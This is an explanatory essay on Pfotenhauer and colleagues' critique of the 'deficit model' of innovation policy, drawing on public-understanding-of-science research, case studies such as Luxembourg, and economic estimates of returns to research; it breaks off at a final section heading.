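# Sebastian Pfotenhauer's critique of the innovation imperative and the "deficit model" of innovation

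## The innovation imperative and the older deficit model of public understanding

The "deficit model of innovation" is policy reasoning that treats a lack of innovation as the main obstacle to social progress. Pfotenhauer, Juhl and Aarden (2019), in *Challenging the “deficit model” of innovation*, argued that governments increasingly describe very different problems as a lack of innovation. In their view, this narrows the options policymakers consider and lets innovation experts decide how society should change.

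Sebastian Pfotenhauer, the first author, trained as a physicist. He took his doctorate at Jena, studied technology policy at MIT, and moved from there into science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how science, technology and society shape one another. He is now professor of innovation research at the Technical University of Munich, where he was founding head of the STS department. He has also worked in the policy world he criticises. He regularly consults for regional and national governments, helped write a 2013 expert report on Alberta's innovation system for the province's government, and has co-written several reports for the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its mostly rich member countries on economic policy.

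Innovation studies is a neighbouring field to STS, close to economics and management. Its scholars ask how innovation arises and how firms and governments can get more of it, and they usually want their answers to be useful to decision-makers. STS scholars are more likely to ask who gets to call something an innovation and who has to live with it. The historian Benoît Godin (2013), in *The Unintended Consequences of Innovation Studies*, accused innovation studies of taking the economic benefits of innovation for granted. This criticism does not fit everyone in the field. Schot and Steinmueller (2018), both innovation scholars, called for policy that aims to change whole socio-technical systems, though they conceded that this approach was still underdeveloped compared with the two that policymakers already use.

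### How innovation became a goal

For a long time "innovation" was an insult. From the eighteenth century onward, according to Godin, people used the word to deny an opponent the right to change things. In the twentieth century it acquired its now dominant meaning, new technology, and people began to use it as an explanation. An economist who found that extra workers and machines did not account for all of the growth over several decades could credit part of the rest to innovation.

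*A Solution Looking for a Problem?* (Pfotenhauer, Aarden and Juhl, 2016), an early conference version of the argument, described how innovation went from an explanation of past growth to something governments pursued in its own right, in the name of a better future. If innovation had made countries rich, the reasoning went, then a country in difficulty must be short of innovation. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a factor can explain a good deal of past growth without being what a particular country now lacks, and not every social problem comes from a lack of growth. The paper calls the resulting outlook the innovation imperative, the assumption that every government, institution and person must pursue more innovation.

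One example is the European Union's target of spending 3% of GDP on research and development, which EU governments adopted as part of the Lisbon strategy, their economic programme for the 2000s. The target measures how much is spent, not what the research is for, so a country that spends 2% has a measurable shortfall before anyone has asked what it needs. Pfotenhauer and his co-authors list low research spending, a risk-averse public, and weak education in science and engineering among the "secondary diagnoses" that usually follow once someone has declared a society insufficiently innovative.

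Not everyone in policy circles took the number so literally. A commentator in the Luxembourg magazine Paperjam called it an indicator at best, certainly not an end in itself, and wanted governments to look at competition, labour markets and how they draw up budgets. Though the commentator rejected the target, they evidently still accepted the innovation imperative, because they ended by hoping for "a culture which celebrates innovation".

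### The model the authors borrowed

The other half of the name comes from a dispute about why people distrust science. The deficit model of public understanding of science is the view that they distrust it because they lack knowledge, so more information will win their support. When some of the public objects to nuclear power, for example, scientists or officials attribute the objection to ignorance about reactors or radiation. Their remedy is education, at school for the young and through the media for everyone else. Scientists decide which facts matter, who has learned enough of them, and what a sensible person would conclude.

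The last step has political consequences. In *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?*, Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007) observed that the model suits decision-makers with technocratic leanings, because an ignorant public has no standing to take part in decisions about science. They also found that Jon D. Miller, who designed influential American surveys of "scientific literacy", included an appreciation of the positive outcomes of science in his 1983 definition of the term. Under that definition, a critic of science cannot count as scientifically literate, however well informed. The definition assumes that knowledge and approval go together, which is something surveys should test.

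The standard British example is the Royal Society's 1985 report *The Public Understanding of Science*, usually called the Bodmer report after the geneticist Walter Bodmer, who chaired the group that wrote it. Bodmer's group wanted every pupil to have a broad science education up to the age of 16 and to keep studying both science and the arts after that. They also wanted more science in the newspapers, and said scientists must learn to talk to the public and regard doing so as a duty.

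Part of their case was economic. They wrote that hostility or even indifference to science among workers, managers and investors weakened industry, and that such attitudes seemed more common in Britain than in the United States, West Germany or Japan. They admitted that the link between public understanding and prosperity might be as hard to quantify as the link between a company's research effort and its profits. This passage already contains most of the deficit model of innovation, because it attributes a nation's loss of ground to its competitors to what its people know and feel.

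The evidence for the diagnosis was thin, and Bodmer's group was fairly open about that. Nearly all the submissions came from people who worked professionally with science, who agreed unanimously that public understanding was inadequate. The available surveys mostly measured attitudes, and they showed that the public was interested in science and cautiously in favour of it. The group therefore asked for research into how to measure understanding and whether improving it had the intended effects. They wrote that wider understanding "will not automatically lead to a consensus about the best answer", though it would lead to better-informed decisions.

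The most famous statement of the deficit model is milder than the model itself. Brigitte Nerlich (2017), who had worked in STS since about 2001, asked who was supposed to have held these views and which studies had shown that they did. She knew of later studies that seemed to find such views among some scientists, but her question was about the original attribution. It is a fair question whenever critics attribute a "model" to other people.

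### Sheep farmers and surveys

The best-known case against the deficit model comes from the Lake District in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills there. Scientists and politicians at first called the effects negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas and gave confident assurances that the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks, ministers extended it indefinitely. The first restrictions covered around 500 Cumbrian farms, and 150 were still restricted years later.

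The sociologist Brian Wynne drew on in-depth interviews with the hill farmers in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). He first traces the scientists' mistaken prediction to the soil. They had based it on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically, so that lambs would take in one dose from the grass and then gradually lose it. The Cumbrian uplands have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, plant roots take it up again, and the lambs go on eating it.

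The farmers had no special knowledge of caesium, but they knew a lot about sheep. Scientists fenced sheep into plots treated with a mineral called bentonite to test whether it would bind the caesium. Farmers warned them that animals used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists carried on, and later quietly abandoned the trials for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but hill farms have so little of it that, one farmer said, the valley would be "reduced to a desert in days".

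Many farmers suspected that the caesium had come from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex. A reactor fire there in 1957 had contaminated much the same area, and the authorities had concealed a good deal about it. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes, roughly two to one in Chernobyl fallout and ten to one in typical Sellafield material, showed that Sellafield was not the source. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium they had measured came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

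According to Wynne, the farmers were judging the scientists as well as the science. They considered whether the experts' predictions came true, whether the experts took any notice of what other people knew, whether they admitted mistakes, and whom they worked for. A better leaflet about radioactivity would have addressed none of these concerns. This is only one case, however, and the experts erred unusually badly in it. Wynne also acknowledged that some of the farmers probably expected more of science than it could deliver. The interviews establish that distrust can have good grounds which the deficit model leaves out, but not how much of the public's scepticism is of this kind.

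For that one needs surveys. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, reanalysed the raw data from 193 nationally representative surveys in 40 countries, carried out between 1989 and 2004. The surveys contained short quizzes (is it true that all radioactivity is man-made?) and questions about attitudes to science in general or to a particular field, such as nuclear power or genetically modified food. For each pairing of a quiz with a set of attitude questions the researchers fitted the same equation:

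attitude = b₀ + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × gender + b₃ × age + b₄ × education + error

The coefficient b₁ measures the association between knowledge and attitude among people of the same gender, age and education. The analysis combined 499 estimates of b₁ in a model that allowed for differences between surveys and between countries.

The pooled figure was 0.08, meaning that someone who scores one standard deviation higher on the quiz is, on average, 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable. For general knowledge, the figure was 0.14 with attitudes to science in general, about zero with attitudes to genetically modified food, and slightly negative with attitudes to environmental science. The match between quiz and topic mattered. With questions on biology and genetics in place of the general quiz, the model's coefficients add up to about 0.07 for modified food. Differences between countries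 accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the estimates.

The association between knowledge and attitudes is real. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, have since found it in all but one of 144 countries.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker. Allum and colleagues deliberately made no causal claim, and causation could easily run the other way, since people who like science have more reason to learn some. Even if the whole association were causal, a campaign that raised the average quiz score by a full standard deviation, an extraordinary achievement for any school system, would shift attitudes by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A general science campaign would barely change attitudes to genetically modified food, where the promoters of public understanding most wanted a shift. However, a weak effect of knowledge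 does not prove that Wynne's alternative is right. The equation has no term for trust, so these results cannot show how much trust matters.

The quizzes test only textbook facts, so a coefficient of 0.08 does not show that facts never change minds. In July 2026, Besley and Yeo complained in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think* that their colleagues in science communication had drawn too broad a conclusion from the finding. They argued that information about risks and benefits, what other people do, or whether a source deserves trust can change beliefs, even when communication is one-way.

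British institutions officially moved away from the deficit model some time ago. A House of Lords committee criticised it in 2000, and the Royal Society, returning to the Bodmer report in 2026, described a dramatic shift towards two-way engagement. The change is less complete among working scientists. Pandey, Sbalchiero and colleagues (2025), in *Indifferent, Dogmatic or Pragmatic*, analysed interviews with 205 scientists, nearly all biologists and physicists, in India, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. The interviewees distinguished between people who do not care about science, people with fixed convictions, and people who want to know what use it is, but they still mostly proposed education and one-way communication. Most of them were volunteers from a survey that about 15% of those invited had completed, so the sample may well lean towards scientists who like to talk about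 such things. If so, it is more striking that they still favoured the old remedy.

### What carries over to innovation

Pfotenhauer, Juhl and Aarden took from the older debate a point about authority, which would hold even if knowledge and attitudes were substantially correlated. Drawing on STS research into the public understanding of science, they argued in their 2016 abstract that talk of a deficit lends legitimacy to experts, limits the solutions that people will consider, and discredits other ways of describing the problem. Whoever defines the deficit also defines who counts as an expert on it and what counts as a remedy. They accordingly made diagnosis, remedy and expertise three of the five dimensions of their 2019 framework.

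The deficit model's reasoning can also be applied to innovation. If a country's problem is a shortage of innovation, the people to consult are those who know how to measure and produce it, and they will recommend more of it. Citizens who object can then be counted, in the next diagnosis, as part of the risk-averse public that is holding the country back.

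## How a social problem becomes a lack of innovation

Pfotenhauer and colleagues define the deficit model of innovation as "routinely" invoking a lack of innovation as the "main" obstacle to social progress. Both quoted words are essential to the definition. A health minister who blames deaths from a disease on the lack of a vaccine is making a specific claim that may well be true. Officials adopt the deficit model when they give much the same explanation for slow growth, carbon emissions and crowded hospitals, and rank it above other explanations each time.

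Pfotenhauer's texts differ slightly on what is lacking. In 2019, he and his co-authors wrote of societies, institutions, scientific activities and individual predispositions that do not favour innovation enough, which is a lack of capacity. *The politics of scaling* (Pfotenhauer, Laurent and colleagues, 2021) restated the idea as a lack of innovative solutions. The difference matters for policy, because a country that lacks a solution, such as a cheap way to store electricity, needs someone to invent it, while the government of a country that lacks capacity may want to change schools, universities, tax law and citizens' attitude to risk.

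The secondary diagnoses in the 2016 conference abstract all concern capacity. Pfotenhauer and colleagues also proposed there to study the model at three levels: deficient societies, deficient institutions and deficient science. The secondary diagnoses roughly fit these levels, though the abstract does not pair them up. A risk-averse public belongs to society, weak science education to institutions, and low research spending to science. A secondary diagnosis gives a ministry something to act on. It also protects the main diagnosis, because a government that raises research spending and sees no benefit can still blame the schools or the public.

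### Five questions for a policy text

The 2019 framework has five dimensions, which the abstract lists but does not define. This account is therefore based on the published abstracts and the authors' other texts, and the wording of the questions is an interpretation.

- Problem diagnosis: what do the writers think is wrong, and what do they think causes it? The authors put the word "because" in capitals in their 2016 abstract. An official can report slow growth and low research spending side by side without claiming that one causes the other, and the deficit model needs the causal claim.
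- Proposed remedy: what do the writers want to do, and which alternatives have they considered? In 2021 Pfotenhauer and colleagues gave the example of obesity, which a government might tackle by regulating the food industry or by encouraging people to track their meals with an app. People often present such options as equivalent, although one puts the burden on companies and the other on the people who are overweight.
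- Role of expertise: whose knowledge settles what the problem is? An authority on how firms develop products may know little about hospitals, but becomes relevant to them once officials have described the trouble with hospitals as a lack of innovation.
- Implied social order: what kind of society would the remedy produce, and what would it require of people? In a later chapter, Juhl, Aarden and Pfotenhauer (2026), in *States of innovation*, argued that innovation has become a way to frame national identity as well as policy priorities. A strategy may therefore contain a picture of the good citizen even if its writers never set one out.
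- Measure of success: how would anyone know that the policy had worked? If the measure is research spending or a place in a ranking, a government can succeed while the original problem remains.

The choice of measure can also favour one theory of innovation over another. Attila Havas compared economists' models of innovation and examined two tools that the European Commission uses to monitor member states. He concluded that the science-push model, in which innovation starts with research, still strongly influenced EU policymakers, even though firms also innovate with knowledge that does not come from research. A country whose firms innovate mainly with such knowledge will look more deficient than it is.

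### Three successful countries

Pfotenhauer and colleagues applied the five dimensions to recent innovation strategies in Luxembourg, Singapore and Denmark. Their abstract doesn't give separate findings for the three countries, but the choice is interesting because all three are rich and do well in the usual comparisons. A 2013 index of "talent competitiveness" from the business school INSEAD, reproduced by the British innovation foundation Nesta, ranked Singapore second in the world, Denmark third and Luxembourg fifth. The *Innovation Indicator 2024* (2024), published by the consultancy Roland Berger with the Federation of German Industries, ranked Singapore and Denmark just behind Switzerland among 35 economies.

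If officials in highly ranked countries say their country lacks innovation, a low ranking cannot be the reason. Their view may still be reasonable. A country may stay near the top because its government worries about falling behind, and one that ranks well overall can still have a real weakness.

The design is limited because officials can be expected to call for more innovation in an innovation strategy. Comparing three of these strategies can show how the reasoning fits together and how it differs between countries. Finding out how often officials apply it to health or housing would require documents from the ministries responsible for those areas.

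### Luxembourg as an illustration

Luxembourg's economy illustrates how the five questions work in practice. This example does not summarize the paper's own case study. Its figures come from *Scarce funds, infinite ideas* (Lopes-Bento, 2026), a policy brief for the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research (LISER).

Incomes and productivity in Luxembourg are high, but productivity growth has slowed and businesses do little research. In 2023 the country's spending on research and development was about 1.0% of GDP, compared with 2.1% in the European Union, 2.7% in China and 3.5% in the United States. In a European survey covering 2020 to 2022, 48.8% of Luxembourg's firms were active in innovation, compared with an EU average of 51.4% and 70.3% in Belgium.

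Suppose a minister reads these figures and announces that productivity growth has slowed because Luxembourg does not innovate enough. The diagnosis is a lack of innovation, and the secondary diagnosis is low research spending. The obvious remedy is more public money for business research, perhaps with a spending target. Anyone who prefers more competition or better management now has to argue that these would also raise innovation.

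The minister will probably turn for expertise to people who study innovation or advise on it for a living. The government has already worked with a private consultancy, TIR Consulting Group, on *The 3rd Industrial Revolution Strategy Study for the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*. The study has chapters on energy, transport, buildings, food, finance and the country's "social model", which is probably a broader range than any single ministry covers.

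In its *Research and Innovation Smart Specialisation Strategy Luxembourg*, Luxembourg's Ministry of the Economy set the goal of a "smart green digital society" and considered the country's position in a "global digital race for economic growth". Describing the economy as a race implies a social order in which citizens who would like things to go more slowly are a handicap.

The minister might promise to raise research spending to the EU average and measure success by that figure. Luxembourg could reach it without becoming more productive, for instance if firms reclassified existing software work as research, or if the new research produced nothing useful.

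### When the diagnosis is a real question

Lopes-Bento, a professor at KU Leuven who also works at LISER, starts from the same figures as this imaginary minister but reasons much more carefully. She offers several explanations and insists that they are hypotheses. One is that Luxembourg specialises in finance and business services, where innovation often takes the form of software, compliance systems or new kinds of service. The standard indicators may miss these, which would make part of the shortage a result of how innovation is measured. She does not think this explains everything, because research spending is also modest in several other business sectors. Another hypothesis is delay, since firms may have to invest in data, skills and reorganisation for some time before a new technology shows up in measured productivity.

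She considers a research grant worth paying only if the firm does more, riskier or more socially valuable research than it would have done without the money. Collaboration between firms helps up to a point, after which the burden of coordination can outweigh the benefits. She wants governments to find the bottleneck before they choose a policy. If firms are unable to grow, she says, finance, regulation, skills and competition policy may matter more than research subsidies. She thinks Luxembourg's priority is not necessarily to spend more.

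One way to test a diagnosis of too little innovation is to ask what finding would lead someone to withdraw it. Lopes-Bento's brief contains possible answers. Better statistics might reveal a good deal of uncounted innovation, or data linking firms to the support they receive might show that the money changes nothing. The minister has no answer if they treat low research spending as proof of a deficit and disappointing results from high spending as proof of a deeper one. The minister would then be assuming the lack of innovation that Lopes-Bento treats as an open empirical question, although both use the same numbers.

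The test does not fully separate the two. Lopes-Bento assumes that innovation is essential for productivity, competitiveness and long-term growth, and writes that the central question is which instruments work, not whether governments should support innovation. The data she asks for could show whether support for innovation makes firms more productive, but not whether faster productivity growth is what people in Luxembourg most need. An analyst using the five dimensions would want to know who had decided that it was.

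A framing can also be correct. Luxembourg may have too little business research, and showing that the minister assumed this does not show that it is false. An innovation diagnosis is especially easy to defend for productivity, because economists have good reasons to connect the two. The minister would have to justify the diagnosis much more fully if the problem were the cost of housing.

### How it differs from similar ideas

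Pro-innovation bias is the presumption that innovation is good and should spread, made before asking which innovation and for whom. In *Governing innovation*, the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff described asking her students at Harvard Law School in 2009 whether they would ever say no to innovation. The class fell silent, and one student shook his head. This was during a severe recession that new financial products had helped cause. The students showed the bias, but the deficit model also requires the claim that some problem persists because there is too little innovation. In the 2019 abstract, the bias is presented as an implication of the deficit model.

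The bias can persist through many controversies over particular technologies. Pfotenhauer (2023), in *From "More Innovation" to "Better Innovation"?*, attributed this partly to governments promoting innovation in general through innovation policy while handling these controversies separately, through technology governance. A scandal over one product then leads to rules for that product, while the case for innovation in general goes unquestioned. Irwin (2023), in *STS and Innovation*, suggested that scholars ask whether particular innovations, and the general idea of innovation, are part of the solution or part of the problem.

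Economists also argue that a country may have too little innovation, but their arguments are more exact. The best known is market failure. Suppose a research project would cost a firm €10 million and earn it €8 million, while other firms would gain €5 million by building on the results. The firm will not go ahead, although the project would leave society €3 million better off. A subsidy of slightly more than €2 million would change the firm's decision, and anything beyond that would be unnecessary. The claimed deficit has a specific cause and a limit, both of which can be checked.

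A system-failure argument is looser. In the theory of national innovation systems, the parts of the system complement one another, and a bottleneck in one can hold back the whole, according to the summary in *Traveling Imaginaries of Innovation*, a Harvard STS Program research proposal. Such a claim can be true and testable, for example when firms cannot hire enough engineers. But almost anything can count as part of the system, including schools and popular attitudes, so the argument has no obvious limit and can easily turn into the deficit model.

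The economic rationales may be getting broader. In *Towards a new role of the state for transformative innovation*, Cantner, Fornahl and Kuhlmann (2026) argued that frameworks built around correcting market failures are inadequate for today's grand societal challenges. They may be right, but the further governments move from a specific market failure, the harder it is to say when a country has enough innovation.

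Technological solutionism closely resembles the deficit model, and Pfotenhauer and colleagues discussed the two together in 2021. They defined solutionism as diagnosing a problem to fit an available solution, often a technological one. One of their examples is EUREF, a privately owned campus in Berlin where companies demonstrate energy and transport technology. Over ten years its promoters presented it in turn as a contribution to Germany's energy transition, to smart cities and to a Green New Deal, while the technologies on display stayed much the same. Solutionists look for problems that suit a particular solution, whereas officials who use the deficit model may not even know what they hope people will invent.

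The last of these ideas comes from Pfotenhauer's earlier work. *Panacea or Diagnosis?* (Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff, 2017) compares what happened when the United Kingdom, Portugal and Singapore each imported the "MIT model" of innovation. Policymakers who admire this model believe that an excellent university, surrounded by supportive policy and ambitious entrepreneurs, can drive the commercialisation of technology and regional growth. MIT has encouraged this belief through partnerships abroad since the 1960s. In Britain, Gordon Brown initiated a joint project between Cambridge and MIT. According to the Harvard STS Program, Cambridge wanted to draw technological benefits from its long history of scientific discovery. It became very good at producing spin-off companies, but arguably fell short of the hope that basic science would drive industry.

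Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff found that the three governments behind these imports had been trying to solve different problems. Each had its own view of what its society lacked and which remedies were acceptable. The differences between the countries therefore could not be explained by the usual approach, which asks how faithfully each country copied the original and attributes disappointing results to poor copying or an unsuitable culture. Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff instead explained the governments' views through sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared ideas of a desirable society that people expect to reach through science and technology. They proposed studying innovation as a diagnosis, in which policymakers prescribe a particular cure for a particular ailment and the society may react badly to it, rather than as a panacea that works everywhere.

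"Innovation as diagnosis" is a method for explaining why countries differ, and a scholar can use it without disapproving of any of the diagnoses. Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff also drew practical advice from it, suggesting that success depends less on how well a society can carry out a universal model than on how well it expresses its own idea of innovation and designs its strategy to match. Their three cases make this plausible but don't establish it, particularly if the countries wanted different things and would judge success differently.

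The deficit model concerns what the diagnoses have in common. The earlier paper emphasises local differences, while the later one emphasises a pattern that recurs around the world, and both use Singapore as a case. The two papers are compatible if countries share the same general complaint but differ in its details. Officials in Singapore and Denmark could agree that their countries need more innovation and still mean quite different things by it.

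## Objections, replies and later revisions

The argument in the 2019 abstract has roughly four premises:

1. Policymakers increasingly treat a lack of innovation as the main obstacle to solving social problems.
2. This narrows the options they consider and pushes aside values that do not support innovation.
3. It hands decisions about large social changes to innovation experts, which raises questions of accountability.
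4. The history of the public understanding of science suggests that such reasoning leads to social and political conflict.

Pfotenhauer and colleagues conclude that innovation policy should become more democratic, inclusive and openly political. Their premises are fairly independent of one another, so someone who doubts that the deficit framing is common could still want more public control over innovation agencies.

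### How common is the framing?

Three innovation strategies are too few to show how often officials reason this way, and policy was arguably already changing when the paper appeared. Schot and Steinmueller (2017), in *Three Frames for Innovation Policy*, the working-paper version of their 2018 article, described how governments' outlook had developed. After the Second World War, governments expected research to produce growth, and they funded it because firms would not pay for knowledge that rivals could use for free. They dealt with any harm afterwards. CFCs, for example, made refrigerators safer, and governments agreed to phase them out only once it was clear that they damaged the ozone layer. In the 1980s, governments worried about international competition and began to pay attention to national innovation systems as well. More recently, some policymakers have started from problems such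 as poverty and climate change, and asked how innovation policy could help transform the systems that supply energy, food and transport.

However, Schot and Steinmueller described this last outlook as still "in the making". The turn to social problems may also support the first premise, because it brings more of these problems within the reach of innovation policy. In *Great expectations*, Laatsit, Grillitsch and Fünfschilling (2025) observed that it has become common to think of innovation policy as the universal tool for societal challenges. They are innovation scholars at Lund University who want an ambitious innovation policy, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem. They examined how far existing policy instruments can overcome the failures that stop whole systems from changing, and concluded that innovation policy has limits. They advise aiming at changes that accumulate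 over time and intervening at critical points.

The observation is still an impression. The claim that innovation policy is a key tool is probably true, but the stronger claim that a lack of innovation is the main obstacle still needs testing against documents from health, housing and other ministries.

### When more research pays

The second premise is less worrying if countries really do have too little innovation and the shortage is expensive. There is good evidence that it can be. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagined a country that stops all innovation for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves a year's spending on innovation, but it reaches every later level of productivity a year late, so it is slightly poorer in every future year. The ratio of benefits to costs is

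ρ = (g / r) ÷ (x / y)

Here x / y is innovation spending as a share of GDP, g is the yearly growth in income per person, and r is the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit is worth for each year people wait for it. For the United States, Jones and Summers put research and development at 2.7% of GDP, growth at 1.8% and the discount rate at 5%. A permanent gain of 1.8% is then worth 36% of one year's GDP. Dividing 0.36 by 0.027 gives 13.3, so a dollar of research brings $13.30 in benefits on average.

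Because the calculation covers the whole economy, it includes the cost of failed projects, and gains that one firm makes at another's expense cancel out. Its weak point is the assumption that research causes all the growth in income per person. Jones and Summers therefore tried several corrections, one at a time:

| Assumption | Benefit per $1 spent |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.10 |
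| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Costs include net private investment in equipment and buildings | $5.30 |
| Costs include all the extra capital that growth requires | $4.00 |
| Official statistics overstate inflation by 1.1 points a year | $21.50 |

They consider about $5 a conservative estimate and write that it is difficult to get below $4, but they also describe one way to do so. If half of productivity growth would have happened without any measured investment, for instance because workers learn on the job, every figure halves and $4 becomes $2, which is still twice the cost.

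A government setting its research budget needs to know what an additional dollar would return, which may be less than the average. Jones and Summers estimated this with a model of economic growth and got between $3.70 and $11.40, depending on how much past discoveries help or hinder later ones. At the low end, doubling the research effort would produce only 17% more innovation, but the extra spending would still pay for itself. The exact figures depend on the model, but studies of individual firms and industries also tend to find high returns to extra research. These findings are a strong reason to think that the United States, at least, spends too little on research.

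The 2025 economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel went to Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for explaining innovation-driven growth (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth*, 2025). The model that Aghion and Howitt published in 1992 gives only qualified support to the innovation imperative, because in it a country can have too much research, a possibility that the deficit model excludes. The prize's background paper, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), describes two opposing effects. Later inventors build on a product even after its maker has lost the market, so the product is worth more to society than to the firm, and firms do too little research. But a firm with a slightly better product can also take over a rival's whole profit, although society gains only the slight improvement, and this leads firms to do too much.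 Which effect is stronger depends on the market and the period.

The figures also leave much of the second premise unrefuted. Jones and Summers say they do not know which innovative activities pay best. GDP neither shows who gains nor subtracts the damage from pollution. Even a return of $13 for every dollar would not show that hospitals are crowded because of a lack of innovation.

The Academy's announcement contains a small example of what worries the critics. The Academy warns that established companies and interest groups who stand to lose will block innovation unless someone manages the conflict constructively. This is sensible advice about a monopolist protecting its profits, but applied to everyone who stands to lose, it treats their objections as an obstacle before anyone has asked whether they are right. The background paper does recommend support for workers who lose their jobs.

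The critics also have not shown that the framing narrowed the options. To do so, they would need a case in which officials considered an alternative and dropped it because it did not count as innovation. Published strategies rarely record such decisions.

### Delegation to experts

Governments routinely delegate decisions to experts, usually with good reason. Ministers set up an agency to judge the side effects of medicines, give it a legal test to apply, and change the law if the results are bad. After the thalidomide disaster, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration began to regulate whether drugs work, as Schot and Steinmueller recount. An innovation agency could be accountable in the same way.

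Pfotenhauer does not seem to object to expert government as such. In an OECD chapter, Winickoff and Pfotenhauer (2018) called the governance of emerging technologies a proper task of governments, because these technologies can disrupt existing social orders. They described this task as balancing private interests and markets with the public good and democratic legitimacy.

The best defence of the third premise is that innovation experts have a much vaguer job than drug regulators, who have the limited task of judging whether a medicine is safe and effective. Experts asked to make a society more innovative may recommend changes to schools, taxes and immigration, and no legal test limits their recommendations. Even so, the abstract says only that delegation "raises questions" of accountability. The advice still takes effect only if elected politicians adopt it, and voters can remove those politicians.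 Finding out who really decided would require tracing a set of recommendations from the consultants' report into law and seeing how much the politicians changed.

### Does the framing cause conflict?

Researchers have tested the older deficit model with surveys, but there appears to be no comparable test of the innovation version. The surveys tested whether people who know more are more supportive, so they would not establish the fourth premise, that people become hostile when officials treat them as deficient. Wynne's study of the Cumbrian farmers is relevant to that premise, but it is a single case.

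The two models also differ in who gets blamed. The older one involves calling people ignorant, which is insulting, whereas hardly anyone is insulted to hear that their country spends 1% of GDP on research. Conflict is more likely later, when the remedy arrives as a particular technology and officials blame the public for resisting it.

In Faszination Forschung's interview *Innovation is about Social Change* (2023), Pfotenhauer argued that appeals to the universal benefits of innovation cannot settle disputes over technology, because people may have reasons for rejecting a technology "that have nothing to do with irrationality or ignorance". His example was the response to genetically modified crops in the 1990s. Americans saw the crops as an extension of existing biotechnology and thought current rules already covered them. Britain was unusually strict because mad cow disease had recently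 damaged trust in official experts. Germany, with its strong environmental movements, moved in small steps under public monitoring.

He is surely right about that, but the example also suggests that conflict depends heavily on a country's history and on trust in its authorities. The deficit framing would be at most one cause among several. To isolate part of its effect, researchers could describe the same hospital reform to some people as a fix for a lack of innovation and to others as a fix for long waiting times, then ask both groups whether they accept the reform and trust the officials behind it.

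### Participation as a new deficit

Even if all four premises are true, the recommended remedy, a more democratic innovation policy, has a difficulty that Pfotenhauer helped to discover. In *Fixing Technology with Society* (2022), Frahm, Doezema and Pfotenhauer studied how the OECD and the European Commission promoted "responsible innovation", an approach in which innovators consider social concerns early on. They found that both organisations relied on a new deficit model, which presented a lack of public engagement as a major barrier to the uptake of new technologies and responsible innovation as the solution. Both organisations therefore wanted to involve the public partly to help the technologies spread.

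Some advocates of responsible innovation use the word "deficit" themselves. In *Why Responsible Innovation?*, von Schomberg (2019) listed six deficits in the global research and innovation system that stop innovations from serving socially desirable objectives. Using the word does not make the list wrong, because a system can lack democratic control, just as Luxembourg may lack business research.

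One could even apply the 2019 framework to the paper's own conclusion. The diagnosis would be a lack of democracy, the remedy would be more participation, and the relevant experts would be STS scholars. The best reply is probably that participation differs from persuasion when participants can change the goal or refuse the technology. If officials measure success by how many people adopt a product, they are using a citizens' panel as market research.

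Doezema and Frahm argue in *The new spirit of technoscience* (2023) that STS has to reassess its familiar criticisms now that policy places society's needs at the centre of technological development. They want scholars to examine their own prescriptions for democracy as closely as everyone else's.

In the Faszination Forschung interview, Pfotenhauer rejected the "check-box" approaches to ethics that he said many funding programmes use. He would rather have organisations let social scientists and civil society ask inconvenient questions. He also thought the biggest unused opportunity for change was in private companies, most of which still lacked a socially responsible approach to innovation, while public research funders had become relatively good at requiring one.

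He had coordinated SCALINGS, a European project on "co-creation", in which developers work on a technology with its users and other people it affects. The project covered robotics, energy and autonomous vehicles, with partners from ten countries, and its main finding was that co-creation is hard to scale up. A nursing robot that works in a Munich clinic will not automatically work in a Barcelona clinic. If each place has to develop its own form of participation, democratic innovation policy will be slow and fairly expensive, and officials will be tempted to go back to the check-boxes.

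### How other scholars responded

Direct criticism of the 2019 paper is scarce, and nobody seems to have published a rebuttal, perhaps only because its likely critics did not read it. Irwin cites citation studies which found that STS and innovation studies had become largely separate fields, though he thinks these studies overstate the separation, since many scholars work in both. In June 2025 the economics index EconPapers listed only five citations of the paper, but it covers little of the STS literature.

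According to Pfotenhauer, innovation scholars complain that STS throws out the "innovation baby with the constructivist bathwater". They say STS scholars are so busy showing how people construct the idea of innovation that they lose sight of innovation's benefits. In a more practical criticism from 2019, which Irwin quotes, Luc Soete told STS scholars to leave their "disciplinary comfort zone" of concepts and frameworks and describe how they would deal with particular problems of sustainability and social inclusion.

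Soete has a point, because the five dimensions of the 2019 framework help an analyst question a strategy but would not help a minister write a better one. Irwin partly agrees, writing that STS scholars "cannot simply stand against innovation" because social and environmental problems require new forms of action. But he also warns that helping innovators can mean heavy compromises.

Pfotenhauer and his colleagues made the clearest extension of the concept, applying it to participation. Other critics have developed similar ideas. Brandão and Bagattolli (2023), in *Bringing Fences Down*, wrote about "critical innovation studies", the wider movement inspired by Benoît Godin's work. Braun (2024), in *Radical reflexivity, experimental ontology and RRI*, coined the word "lyseology" for using science to convince policymakers and the public that the present lacks something a new technology should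 supply. He criticizes responsible innovation for leaving this habit unchallenged.

In *Encountering Innovation, Countering Innovation*, Irani is more sceptical than Pfotenhauer. She argues that class, race, gender and nationalism shape which new things people find desirable. One of her examples is San Diego's "smart streetlights" programme, where she thinks the ideology of innovation devalued or erased residents' existing creativity and knowledge.

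### From "more" to "better" innovation

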